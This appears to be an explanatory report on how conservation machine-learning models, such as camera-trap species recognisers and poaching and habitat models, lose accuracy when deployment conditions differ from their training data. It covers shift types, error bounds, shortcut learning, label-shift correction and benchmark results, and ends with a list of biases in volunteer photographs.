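# Conservation models under conditions unlike their training data: how they fail, who is put at risk, and how to detect it early

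## Conservation models and the conditions they are trained for

A conservation model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output informs or triggers the protection of species or habitats. Conservation staff use these models to identify animals in camera images, map where a species can live, plan ranger patrols, and switch protective devices on and off. Most are trained by supervised learning. *Perspectives in machine learning for wildlife conservation* (Tuia, Kellenberger and colleagues, 2022) explains that in this method an algorithm receives many inputs, such as photographs, with the correct answer for each, and learns a mathematical function that should also give correct answers for new inputs.

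Developers collect those examples in particular places, seasons and years, with particular equipment. The deployment context, meaning the places, times, sensors, species and human activities around the model when people use it, never matches the examples exactly. A distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of the training data and the deployment data. Many shifts are harmless, but others raise the error rate without any visible sign, because a model trained on forest images from one country will still return a label and a score for a grassland image from another.

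### Four families of model

Species recognisers detect or name animals in images, video or sound. A widely used example is SpeciesNet, which Google released as open-source software in 2025. It works on photographs from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras, usually fixed to trees). A separate model, MegaDetector, first draws a box around the animal. SpeciesNet then classifies the contents of the box and returns a label with a score. According to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026), SpeciesNet has 2,498 categories, and Google trained it on over 65 million labelled images.

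Decisions based on these models are often a few steps removed from the images. Idaho has to keep its population of protected wolves stable, and its Department of Fish and Game relies on camera traps to estimate that population. Tuia and colleagues report that the department collected 11 million images in one year and that MegaDetector let it fully automate the analysis of 9.5 million of them. When staff labelled by hand, they finished about five years after collecting the images. With the detector they finished before the next season began, but nobody looks at most of the images.

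A species distribution model predicts where a species occurs from environmental conditions such as temperature and land cover. Developers fit it to records of where observers have found the species, and it produces a map of suitable habitat, which planners use to site reserves or choose where to release animals. The Mammal Society's *Use of AI in Conservation* gives the example of translocation, or moving animals to a new site, where a model uses prey availability, human disturbance and vegetation cover to identify suitable release areas. Ecologists still supply the model's parameters and choose the scenarios. If the map is wrong, people may not notice until the animals have lived in the wrong place for some time.

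Poaching models rank the squares of a park map by the risk that someone will hunt or set snares there, and the rankings are used to decide where to send the next patrol. The inputs are usually rangers' records from earlier patrols, terrain, roads and distance from villages. Rangers find snares only where they walk, so a square with no records may be safe or may not have been visited. In *Artificial Intelligence and Conservation*, Fang, Tambe and colleagues present about five years of joint research on poaching patterns and security against poachers.

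Some devices act on a detection without waiting for a person. *Conservation by algorithm* mentions thermal, acoustic and ultrasound sensors that work together in real time to slow wind turbines by turning their blades edge-on to the wind, which reduces deaths of bats and birds. Alarm systems are nearly as automatic, but a ranger still decides how to answer an alarm. When Tuia and colleagues wrote, Wildlife Protection Solutions had more than 400 connected cameras in 18 countries. It ran the photographs through MegaDetector, alerted managers when an unauthorised person or vehicle appeared, and detected at least one real threat a week. In the Zoological Society of London's Instant Detect, which Cookson (2019) described in a Kenyan park in *Science v poachers*, the first detection comes from a hidden metal detector, which reacts to guns and knives and switches on a camera.

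### How developers score a model

Before release, developers divide their labelled data into training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which they use only to score it. A fixed camera photographs the same few territorial animals against the same background, and Tuia and colleagues point out that images from one sensor remain strongly correlated even when they are taken days or weeks apart. If developers split all the images at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images, and the score will overstate how well the model works. They can avoid this by using a held-out site, a location whose data are all kept out of training and used only for testing. This comes closer to the conditions the model will meet when someone puts up a camera somewhere new.

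Recall is the share of real cases that a model finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Tuia and colleagues report that better methods for detecting large mammals in the Kuzikus reserve in Namibia raised recall from 20% to 80% at the same precision of 75%. If the images contained 100 animals, the older method would find 20, while the newer one would find 80 and produce about 27 false reports. A manager who saw only the precision would think the two methods were equally good.

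Birch and Morris report results for SpeciesNet on a held-out set of camera-trap projects. The system finds 99.4% of the images that contain animals, which is its recall for animals of any kind. It gives a species-level label 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those labels are correct, so it names the right species for about 78% of the animals. The rest get a wrong name or a coarser label, such as a family. These figures are averages over many species and places. A manager may need only the recall for one rare cat in one valley, which could be quite different.

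Users can trade recall against precision by changing how confident the model must be before it reports a detection. For a system that detects poachers on camera, missed poachers were more or less unacceptable, but too many false alarms would have made the system useless to a park with limited resources (BigDATAwire, 2019).

Projects usually control this with the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to each output. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) reports these scores for 13 images from Queensland, most of them of feral pigs. The model labelled eight images as wild boar, with scores between 0.66 and 0.99. Its top guess for another image was a large-antlered muntjac, a deer from Vietnam and Laos, at 0.21, and for another a domestic dog, at 0.44. In both cases the software gave a broader group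 instead of a species, as its designers intended. The model also wrongly labelled one image as blank, with a score of 0.72, an error that Sharma and Zhao note it can make. The 13 images demonstrate the software but do not measure its accuracy. Still, the false blank is the most worrying result, because many projects use a recogniser so that staff can skip the blanks.

Sharma and Zhao suggest treating scores above 0.9 as probably reliable and checking those between 0.6 and 0.9 by eye. Such advice assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right. About 90% of the labels scored 0.9, for example, should be correct. Developers have to test calibration on labelled data, just as they test accuracy, and good calibration at one set of sites is weak evidence of good calibration at another.

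### What can change between training and use

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a thesis on deployed models, sorts distribution shifts by which part of the problem changes.

Here, x is the input (a photograph, or the climate and land cover of a map square) and y is the correct answer (a species, or presence or absence). *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* defines types of shift by whether the distribution of x, of y, or of y given x changes.

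In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Camera traps are a standard example. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap images, as a test case because illumination, camera angle and background differ between cameras. A leopard photographed against a new background produces different pixels, but the correct label is still "leopard". The inputs can also change when the cameras stay in place. Birch and Morris mention a Colombian camera network whose data suggest that some mammals are becoming more nocturnal, perhaps to avoid threats. If so, the same cameras will take more night images of these animals.

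In a label shift the frequencies of the classes change, while the appearance of each class stays the same. The Conversation's *AI in nature conservation* gives a hypothetical case: a sound recogniser trained on city recordings might "hear" pigeons everywhere when someone uses it in a natural area. Pigeons sound alike in both places. They are common in the city, however, and a model that has learned to expect them will tend to settle doubtful sounds in their favour. (City noise would add a covariate shift, and in the field the two usually arrive together.)

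Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. Suppose a distribution model has learned that a certain hawk nests in old forest and avoids towns. If the hawk starts nesting in town parks, land cover and temperatures that used to indicate its absence now indicate its presence, and the old map is wrong even though every input is familiar. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest type of shift for any learning method. No model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned, so it needs further training when they occur, possibly with new labelled examples.

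A species absent from training poses a different problem from a change in the frequency of known species, because the correct label is not among the model's options. Some writers still treat it as label shift; *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), for instance, illustrates label shift with the addition of a new class. Google's *SpeciesNet*, according to its documentation, has a fixed set of labels. For an animal outside that set, it can at best return a broader group or "unknown", and at worst the name of a similar species. The musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl had no label of their own, so the Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained its own version of the model to recognise them.

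When given an image's location, SpeciesNet also applies a geographic filter that replaces any predicted species on the region's disallowed list with a broader group. Google warns that without a location, the software may predict a kangaroo for an image from England. The filter removes many such errors, but Sharma and Zhao caution that it can also suppress a correct identification when an animal has escaped or people have introduced it. A wildlife agency would want to know about an introduced predator early.

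### From a shift to a harm

This report uses "overexposure to risk" as a working term for when animals or people are in greater danger than decision-makers believe, because protection relied on a model that is no longer accurate. The term is not established in ecology or machine learning. It describes a sequence in which conditions change, the model's errors grow, a decision relies on those errors, and the place that needs protection does not get it.

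A wind farm may slow its turbines when ultrasound detectors pick up bats. If a bat with an unfamiliar call moves into the area and the recogniser misses most of its calls, the blades keep turning and the log shows little bat activity, so the operator withholds protection without knowing it. Protection can also end up in the wrong place, as when rangers patrol last year's poaching hot spots after the poachers have moved. Or an agency may remove protection by reopening a closed area because camera records no longer show the species. People can be at risk too. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends a phone alert when a camera photographs a particular species, which can help reduce conflict between people and wildlife. If the software misses an animal, a farmer who relies on these alerts has reason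 to think the path is clear.

A model's error may not lead to a wrong decision, and a wrong decision may not cause harm. Idaho's wildlife department, for example, uses SpeciesNet as a first pass before human verification, so a misidentified elk may never reach a population estimate. Each step therefore needs its own evidence. A drop in measured accuracy shows that errors rose on some set of data. Showing that an error led to a wrong decision requires evidence that somebody used the output and would have chosen differently without the error. Documenting harm requires evidence that an animal or person was harmed and good reason to connect the harm with the decision.

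That reassurance depends on the people who do the checking. Seymour and colleagues point out that these tools are error-prone and that ecologists' field experience is declining, so accurate validation is not guaranteed. They add that the need for large training sets could leave out rare or cryptic species altogether, which could affect conservation planning and funding. Scienceline's *When code becomes conservation* (2021) reported that an algorithm had missed some animals in camera data entirely. It also quoted researchers' concern that inaccurate data could lead to harmful policy.

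False alarms can cause harm by making a device act when it shouldn't. For example, a device that offers poisoned bait to foxes might, on a dark night, offer it to a native marsupial of about the same size and kill it. Overexposure, by contrast, happens when people rely on protection they don't get. The two harms call for opposite adjustments to the device's threshold. A stricter threshold spares more marsupials but lets more foxes past. False alarms can also lead to overexposure, since rangers who have answered twenty of them may not hurry to the next alarm.

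### Transfer context bias and an early warning

When people rely on a model outside the conditions it suits, it is often because it worked well somewhere else. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), Danks and London call this transfer context bias. It arises when people use an algorithm outside its intended contexts, such as when a self-driving car built for American roads is used in Britain, where traffic keeps left. Training data bias comes from data that misrepresent the context the developers had in mind. Which bias applies depends on what the developers intended, so if they had meant the car for the whole world, the same failure would count as training data bias. Danks and London concede that transfer context bias is arguably the user's fault, not the algorithm's. By their distinction, a recogniser sold as global that fails in a country with few training images has a training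 data problem. A recogniser built for a single park has a transfer problem when another park downloads and uses it.

Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, applied the idea to ecological settings. They illustrate it with a model that suits a large industrial farm with plenty of data but could give flawed and damaging results on a small farm. They see this risk growing as companies and individuals adopt off-the-shelf software. They also report that simpler models of forests and carbon storage had already led to controversy, partly over this kind of transfer. Conditions can also change where a model is already in use. Galaz and colleagues describe rapid ecological change as leading to "a type of concept drift", and judge that systems built on historical conditions are likely to fail as ecosystems shift.

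The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* restates both points slightly more cautiously, saying that such systems "may" fail. It also defines allocative harm as certain people or groups not receiving opportunities or resources. This closely resembles withheld protection, but it covers only people.

In February 2019, Oliver Wearn, Robin Freeman and David Jacoby, who work in conservation, published a comment piece arguing that the unintended consequences of AI should be taken seriously. In *Responsible AI for Conservation?* (2019), a post on the conservation-technology forum WILDLABS, Wearn asked colleagues for possible or actual examples of such consequences in conservation, and for ways to develop algorithms that would reduce harm to wildlife and people. He noted that other fields already had well-publicised cases. One reply came from someone who worked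 on responsible technology elsewhere, whose shared list of resources had essentially nothing on conservation.

Guidance and use have both grown since then. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026), a July preprint, finds that adoption has rapidly outpaced governance and ethical guidance. Its seven principles deal with social impacts, proportionality, consent, accountability, rights and privacy, but none is specifically about checking whether a deployed model still works.

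## Theory of why errors grow when conditions change

A test score estimates future performance on the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as the test data. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the standard guarantee fails without this assumption. A developer can test a recogniser on 10,000 independent images from one reserve and know its error rate there to within about a percentage point, yet have no guarantee for the reserve next door. Theorists can still put a limit on the extra error, explain where much of it comes from, and say what a manager would have to assume to measure it without new labels.

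### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved such a limit for models that answer yes or no, such as whether an image contains a leopard. They call the training conditions the source domain and the new conditions the target domain. Leaving aside a sampling term that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows, the limit is:

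target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

The source error is how often the model is wrong under the training conditions, which an ordinary test set estimates well. The joint error is the lowest total error across the two domains of any model that the developer's method could have produced. If it is small, at least one of those models would work well in both domains, even if training did not find it, but if it is large, none of them would.

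The divergence measures how much two models' rate of disagreement can differ between source images and target images. It is twice the largest gap between the two rates, over all pairs of models that the method could have produced. Calculating it requires no labels, because one can see that two models disagree without knowing which is right.

The limit follows from three inequalities. The deployed model's target error is at most the ideal model's target error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target data. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source data plus half the divergence. The models can disagree on source data only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

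Suppose the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.30 and the joint error is 0.04 (invented figures). The target error then cannot exceed 0.39, but it could still be 0.05. The divergence is calculated from the worst pair of models, and the deployed model and the ideal one may be a much better pair. For example, if the new cameras print the date in a different corner, the divergence is large because some possible model reacts to that corner, but a recogniser that ignores the corner loses no accuracy.

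Searching every pair of models is impractical, so Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2, the maximum, if it sorts every input correctly. A classifier that sorts 65% of a balanced set correctly puts half the divergence at 0.30. This method can only underestimate the true divergence, so a sum that uses it is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the error. The sum may also be too high to be useful. Two fixed cameras have different backgrounds, so a classifier could probably tell their images apart nearly every time. Half the divergence would then be close to 1, which makes the limit uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

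Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews by training models on one kind of product and testing them on clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was by itself well above one half, and they warn that their plots of the bound are not "numerical proxies for the true error". However, models trained on more distant kinds of product did make more errors on clothing. For a conservation agency, the distance is therefore better suited to ranking sites by how much they need checking than to forecasting the error at any one site.

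The joint error is harder to deal with because estimating it requires labels from the new place. In the example of the hawk that starts nesting in town parks, suppose the climate and land cover of every map square stay the same, but the correct answer changes in 15% of squares. The divergence is zero because the inputs are identical. The joint error is at least 0.15 because any single map must be wrong about each changed square either before or after the change. A map that was wrong in 5% of squares before the change could now be wrong in 10% to 20%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes more generally that making source and target data look more alike may not be enough when no model has a low error on both.

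Labels from the new place help directly. Ben-David and colleagues also derived a limit on the error of models trained on a mixture of source and target data. In an illustration with figures close to those of the review data, the limit was lowest with no source data once there were about 3,130 labelled target examples, however many source examples the developer had.

### How a recogniser learns the background

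Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. It had learned to classify the pictures by position. Position and shape predicted the label equally well in the training data, so the network had no way to learn from that data that shape was what mattered.

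Camera-trap images offer a similar shortcut, because the background often indicates which species is likely. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) explains that a classifier learns about backgrounds as well as animals because the labels do not indicate which part of the image they refer to.

A model can still rely on the background when the animal's shape is enough to give the right answer every time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show two reasons for this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. For example, the training images might show most camels on sand and a few on grass, and most cows on grass and a few on sand.

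One reason, called geometric skew, is that a large group contains more awkward cases than a small one, such as a camel half hidden behind a bush. Most camels appear on their usual background, so most of the awkward cases do too. Shape alone separates these cases from the other class by only a narrow gap, and using the background widens it. The few camels on grass include hardly any awkward cases, so their shape can outweigh the misleading background. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes will therefore use the background as well as shape.

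The other reason, statistical skew, applies even without awkward cases. Training changes a model in small steps, and the background gains weight early because it usually agrees with the label. Further training reduces that weight, but in a linear classifier some of it remains after any finite number of steps.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by adding a two-valued feature that stood in for a background colour. They varied how often the feature matched the correct class in training, then reversed the match at test time. Accuracy fell further when the feature had matched more often in training. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers, but they also produced both effects in neural networks.

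Randomly splitting images from the same cameras into training and test sets hides this growth in error. Suppose 90% of the animals at one waterhole are zebras. The rule "this waterhole means zebra" is right for 90% of that camera's training images and about 90% of its test images. In terms of the bound, the test data are part of the source domain, so the score measures only the source error. The rule doesn't help at a new waterhole. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), the classifier's error was 41% at cameras kept out of training, compared with 19% at familiar ones.

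*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a British recogniser whose developers grouped similar images and assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing, to keep near-copies of training images out of the test set. Their audit found no such near-copies in the validation and test sets, but 16–18% of the images in those sets still shared a camera view with a training image. Separating near-copies is therefore a weaker safeguard than holding out whole sites.

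A model can also use an individual animal's identity as a shortcut. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) describes a test set with two camera locations and four named chimpanzees that never appear in training. One of the four, Tasha, appears in videos both with and without signs of the disease, so a model that only recognised her could not classify both kinds of video correctly.

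Researchers can also directly measure how much a model relies on the background as a shortcut. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, studied models that identify individual jaguars, a task that should depend on coat pattern. They made two versions of each photograph, one showing only the jaguar and one with the jaguar replaced by plausible scenery generated by software. They divided each model's matching score on the scenery by its score on the jaguar. Of 16 models not tuned for the task, three had a ratio above 1, meaning they matched better from the scenery alone than from the jaguar alone. The lowest ratio, 0.52, belonged to a model trained on wildlife, while a general-purpose model with the same architecture had 1.03. Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance on the background, since the second most accurate model had a ratio of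 0.77. The study covers one species in the Brazilian Pantanal, and the ratios could be quite different elsewhere.

*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) reports that cropping images to the animal, which removes much of the background, makes models depend less on location. The site can also indicate how common each species is there, and cropping does not address this. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-rays. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate and predicted reasonably well while learning little about the disease.

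### When a species becomes rare

A change in how common a species is can make a model's reports less reliable, even if the model recognises each animal as well as before. In an invented example, a model has a recall of 0.90 for a certain cat and wrongly reports the cat in 1% of the images that do not contain it. Of 10,000 images from the test site, 1,000 show the cat. The model finds 900 of them and raises 90 false alarms, so its precision is 900/990, or 0.91.

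At a new site, only 0.5% of images show the cat, or 50 in 10,000. The model finds 45 of them and raises about 100 false alarms among the other 9,950 images. Precision falls to 0.31, so more than two in three reports are wrong. To restore precision to 0.91, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.05% without losing any recall.

Overall accuracy, the usual summary score, does not reveal the problem. It is the share of all images that the model gets right, and it rises from 98.1% to 99.0% because empty images and images of other species are easy to classify and there are more of them. Raw counts of reports can also understate a decline. If the two sets of images came from one site before and after a collapse, the number of images showing the cat would have fallen by 95%, from 1,000 to 50, but the number of reports would have fallen by only 85%, from 990 to about 145.

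### When an alert replaces a closure

Missed animals matter more when a model replaces an older form of protection. In another invented example, whales approach a shipping lane 200 times a year, and each approach would be dangerous if ships were passing at full speed. A seasonal closure covers 160 of these approaches but misses the 40 that come early or late. Closures are expensive, so the port replaces this one with underwater microphones and a recogniser that halts traffic whenever it detects a whale.

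In trials the recogniser has a recall of 0.90. It would leave 20 approaches unprotected, half as many as the closure. Then the whales change their calls, or a new ferry raises the background noise, and recall falls to 0.50. This leaves 100 approaches unprotected, five times as many as the port believes and two and a half times as many as under the closure. The break-even point is a recall of 0.80, the share of approaches that the closure covered. An alert system that replaces an existing measure has to do at least as well as that measure under current conditions.

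The port's log holds 180 alerts at a recall of 0.90 and 100 at a recall of 0.50. Managers who still assume a recall of 0.90 will estimate that the 100 alerts mean about 111 approaches, of which 11 went undetected. They will wrongly conclude that fewer whales came and that the lane was safer than the year before.

Whale deaths would be slow to reveal that the recogniser was performing worse than promised. If one unprotected approach in 50 kills a whale, the port expects an average of 0.4 deaths a year, but the true average is 2. Even at that higher rate, about 13% of years would pass without a death. A single death would also be weak evidence of a problem, since at least one would occur in a third of years even if the recogniser worked as promised.

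The danger in this example comes from removing the closure. If the port had kept the closure and used the alerts only in the other months, a recall of 0.50 would have left 20 approaches unprotected, and a recogniser that detected nothing would have left 40.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

The port's 100 alerts are consistent with 111 approaches if recall is 0.90, or 200 approaches if recall is 0.50. The managers could not determine which is true by collecting more alerts of the same kind. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

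Suppose a developer has complete knowledge of the source data, including the correct answers, and of the target inputs, but not the correct answers for those inputs. The developer can then determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target only if some further assumption fixes the probability of each answer for every target input.

The proof considers two possible versions of the truth, A and B, that both fit what the developer knows. For some images, a leopard is more probable under A than under B. Suppose a model answers "no leopard" for exactly those images, and "leopard" wherever a leopard is less probable under A than under B. Its error is higher if A is true than if B is true. But the developer's data are the same in both cases, so any method of estimating the error must give the same number, which is wrong in at least one case.

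Each method of estimating accuracy depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, and practical estimators can still work well where their assumption roughly holds. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the site, because the unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

### Assumptions that restore an estimate

Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, developers can use importance weighting. They weight each labelled source example by how much more common its kind of input is in the target:

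weight = frequency in the target ÷ frequency in the source

Suppose a recogniser is wrong on 5% of day images and 20% of night images, and 80% of the labelled test images were taken by day. Its overall error is 8%. At a new site, where the animals are more nocturnal, only 30% of images are taken by day. Weighting each day image in the test set by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each night image by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, gives a weighted error of 15.5% without labelling any new images. The same weights can also be used in training, as Shimodaira proposed in 2000.

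The method requires every kind of target input to occur in the source. If the test set had no night images, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. If only ten of its 1,000 images were taken at night, each would get a weight of 70, and 70% of the estimate would depend on those ten images. The method also assumes that night images from the new site are like those in the test set. If the new cameras have a weaker flash, the 20% figure no longer applies.

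For label shift, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each label to images of each true class. They build it from labelled source data. If the appearance of each class stays the same, those rates carry over to the new site, and the only unknowns are the new class frequencies. With two classes, the rare cat and everything else, there is one equation to solve:

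share of images reported = recall × cat's share + false-alarm rate × (1 − cat's share)

At the new site, the model reported the cat in about 1.45% of images. With a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the cat's estimated share is (0.0145 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.5%, which matches its true share. With many species, the developer solves one such equation for each label, all together. Dividing each species' new frequency by its old one gives the weights for re-estimating the error or retraining the model.

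This can work even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but every species at the new site must occur in the training data, and the model's outputs must differ enough between species. If the model cannot tell two antelope species apart at all, the equations have no unique solution. In that case, a variant that uses the model's scores instead of its top labels may still work. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes both versions and later alternatives.

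For rare species, even a small error in the assumption can make the estimate misleading. Suppose the cat is absent from a new site, but unfamiliar vegetation raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.4%. The correction still uses 1%, so it would estimate that about 45 in 10,000 images show the cat.

Choosing the wrong assumption can do even more damage. Garg and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the same data are consistent with either covariate shift or label shift. The cat recogniser can illustrate this if, for simplicity, we divide its images into only two kinds, those it reports and those it doesn't. Under covariate shift, the chance that a reported image shows the cat stays at the old 91%, and the chance that an unreported one does stays at 1.1%. The table shows the same 10,000 images under each assumption, with rounded figures.

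| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported as the cat | 145 | 145 |
| Correct reports | 45 | 131 |
| Cat images missed | 5 | 109 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Under label shift, the cat is very rare and the model finds nearly all of its images, whereas under covariate shift the cat is almost five times as common and the model misses close to half of them. Checking 50 of the reported images would soon show which explanation is closer, since about 16 would be correct under label shift and about 45 under covariate shift. Neither may be right, however, because a new site usually changes both the backgrounds and the mix of species. To find out how many cat images the model misses, somebody also has to check images it did not report. One in 90 of those would show the cat under covariate shift, but only about one in 2,000 under label shift.

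## Controlled tests on image and sound collections

Researchers can measure how much worse a model performs at new sites by testing it on two sets of labelled images, one of new images from its training cameras and one from sites left out of training. The task and scoring rule are the same for both sets, so most of the difference between the two scores should come from the change of site.

### The same species at a new camera

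Beery and colleagues designed their test so that little would change except the camera's location. They picked 20 locations at random from a larger set in the American Southwest, where the animals and plants are much the same throughout. The 57,868 images show 15 classes of animal or no animal. The team used nine locations only for testing and one to choose which version of the model to keep. At the other ten, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. They alternated days because vegetation and the mix of species change with the seasons, which made the test harder when they split the images at a single date.

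The classifier's error rate rose from 19% at familiar cameras to 41% at new ones when it was given whole images, and from 8.1% to 19.6% when it was given only a crop around the animal. Cropping roughly halved the error rate at both groups of cameras, but the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new camera. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a label shift probably does not explain the higher error at new cameras.

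Adding more images from the same cameras hardly helped. Accuracy on crops from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap. They also estimated that a class needs about 10,000 training examples to match, at new cameras, the error rate that 500 examples give at familiar ones. That estimate is rough, because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation in error.

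Animal detection transferred to new cameras better than species identification did. The team scored detectors by mean average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. On single images, it fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones. When they used the most confident detection from each burst of images, it was about 85% at both. This supports the two-step design of systems such as SpeciesNet. But when the threshold was low enough for these 2018 detectors to reach 95% recall, precision was only 1%, or about 99 false detections for every correct one.

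### Many cameras and many rare species

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned a much larger camera-trap collection, iWildCam, into a standard test. It has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, sorted into 182 classes, including "empty". They randomly assigned 243 cameras to the training set and 48 others to the main test set. A smaller test set contains images that the training cameras took on other days.

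Their main measure is macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of this number over all species, with each species counted equally, whether it has ten images or ten thousand. Koh and colleagues chose it because endangered species are rare and often matter most. The table shows macro F1 (from 0 to 100) and ordinary accuracy for five ways of training the same kind of network.

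| Training method | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| Equal weight for each class | 42.2 | 26.2 | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 59.9% | 59.8% |

Accuracy changes much less than macro F1 when models are tested on new cameras. With standard training, accuracy fell by 4 points and macro F1 by 16. With Group DRO, accuracy rose slightly while macro F1 fell by more than 13 points. About a third of the images are empty, and good results on these and on common species can hide losses on rare species, as in the example of the rare cat.

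Three of the methods were meant to help with shifts of this kind. CORAL trains the model to represent images from different cameras with similar statistics, Group DRO concentrates training on the camera with the highest error, and IRM trains the model to use features that support the same classification rule at every camera. Only CORAL beat standard training at new cameras, by less than 2 points. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM did so badly partly because its penalty is hard to estimate for cameras with few images.

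The result also depends on which new cameras are tested. On another 32 unseen cameras, which the team used to tune the models, standard training gave a macro F1 of 37.4, higher than on the main test set, but an accuracy of only 62.7%. The two sets differ in which species they contain and in how many images are empty. A single score for new cameras therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do at any one camera.

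*WILDS* can't show how often a change of place hurts a model, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets in which performance dropped substantially. An appendix describes others in which it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. A model may also do worse at new sites just because those sites are harder. The best way to check would be to train a second model on the new cameras and test it there, but this takes a lot of labelled data. Koh and colleagues instead relied on random assignment to make the old and new cameras about equally hard, and left this check on iWildCam to future work.

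### Later results at new cameras

It is unclear how much of the 16-point gap remains. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the highest macro F1 at new iWildCam cameras among the methods it compares, all of which start from the same version of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions. That result alone does not show that the gap has narrowed, because a better model can raise scores equally at familiar and new cameras. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tests four versions of CLIP at both kinds of camera but scores them by accuracy, which can stay level while a model gets worse at identifying rare species.

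*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for DeepFaune-SSA, a recogniser built for one region. The model identified the correct species in 90.1% of images from datasets unlike its training data, with a macro F1 of 90.2. Accuracy ranged only from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that the model does not depend on one kind of background. The detector missed the animal in 1.6% of images.

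The DeepFaune-SSA classifier reached a macro F1 of 99.1 on data like its training data, but the animals had already been cropped from the images. When a detector had to find the animals first, F1 was 91.6, and many of the apparent false alarms were real animals that nobody had labelled. The difference between 99.1 and 90.2 therefore does not isolate the effect of the new conditions. The score of 90.2 also does not mean that the iWildCam problem is solved, since the images and species are different.

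A new region usually has different species as well as different scenery. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes its dataset as the first designed to test models in a new region with a partly different list of species. *WildIng* (2026) studies the same problem with images from the Serengeti savanna and the dry American Southwest. These tests are closer to what happens when a park downloads a model from another continent, but they are harder to interpret because the scenery, equipment and animals can all change together.

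### Biases in volunteers' photographs

Developers also train recognisers on photographs from volunteers, who choose where to go and what to photograph. *DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) studied how those choices affect accuracy, using nearly 7.5 million photographs of more than 7,500 plant species along the west coast of North America. The photographs come from iNaturalist, where volunteers post sightings and help each other identify them.

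The team divided the collection in five ways, each of which matches a known bias:

- Place: heavily modified land against wilderness. Over 90% of the photographs come from heavily modified land and about 6% from wilderness, although wilderness covers about 48% of the area.
- Time: the City Nature Challenge, an annual event in late April, against the rest of the year. The event produced less than 6% of the observations but more than half of the species.
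- Species: all photographs of common species against at most 300 of each.
- Observer: people with fewer than 50 well-documented observations against people with more than 1,000.
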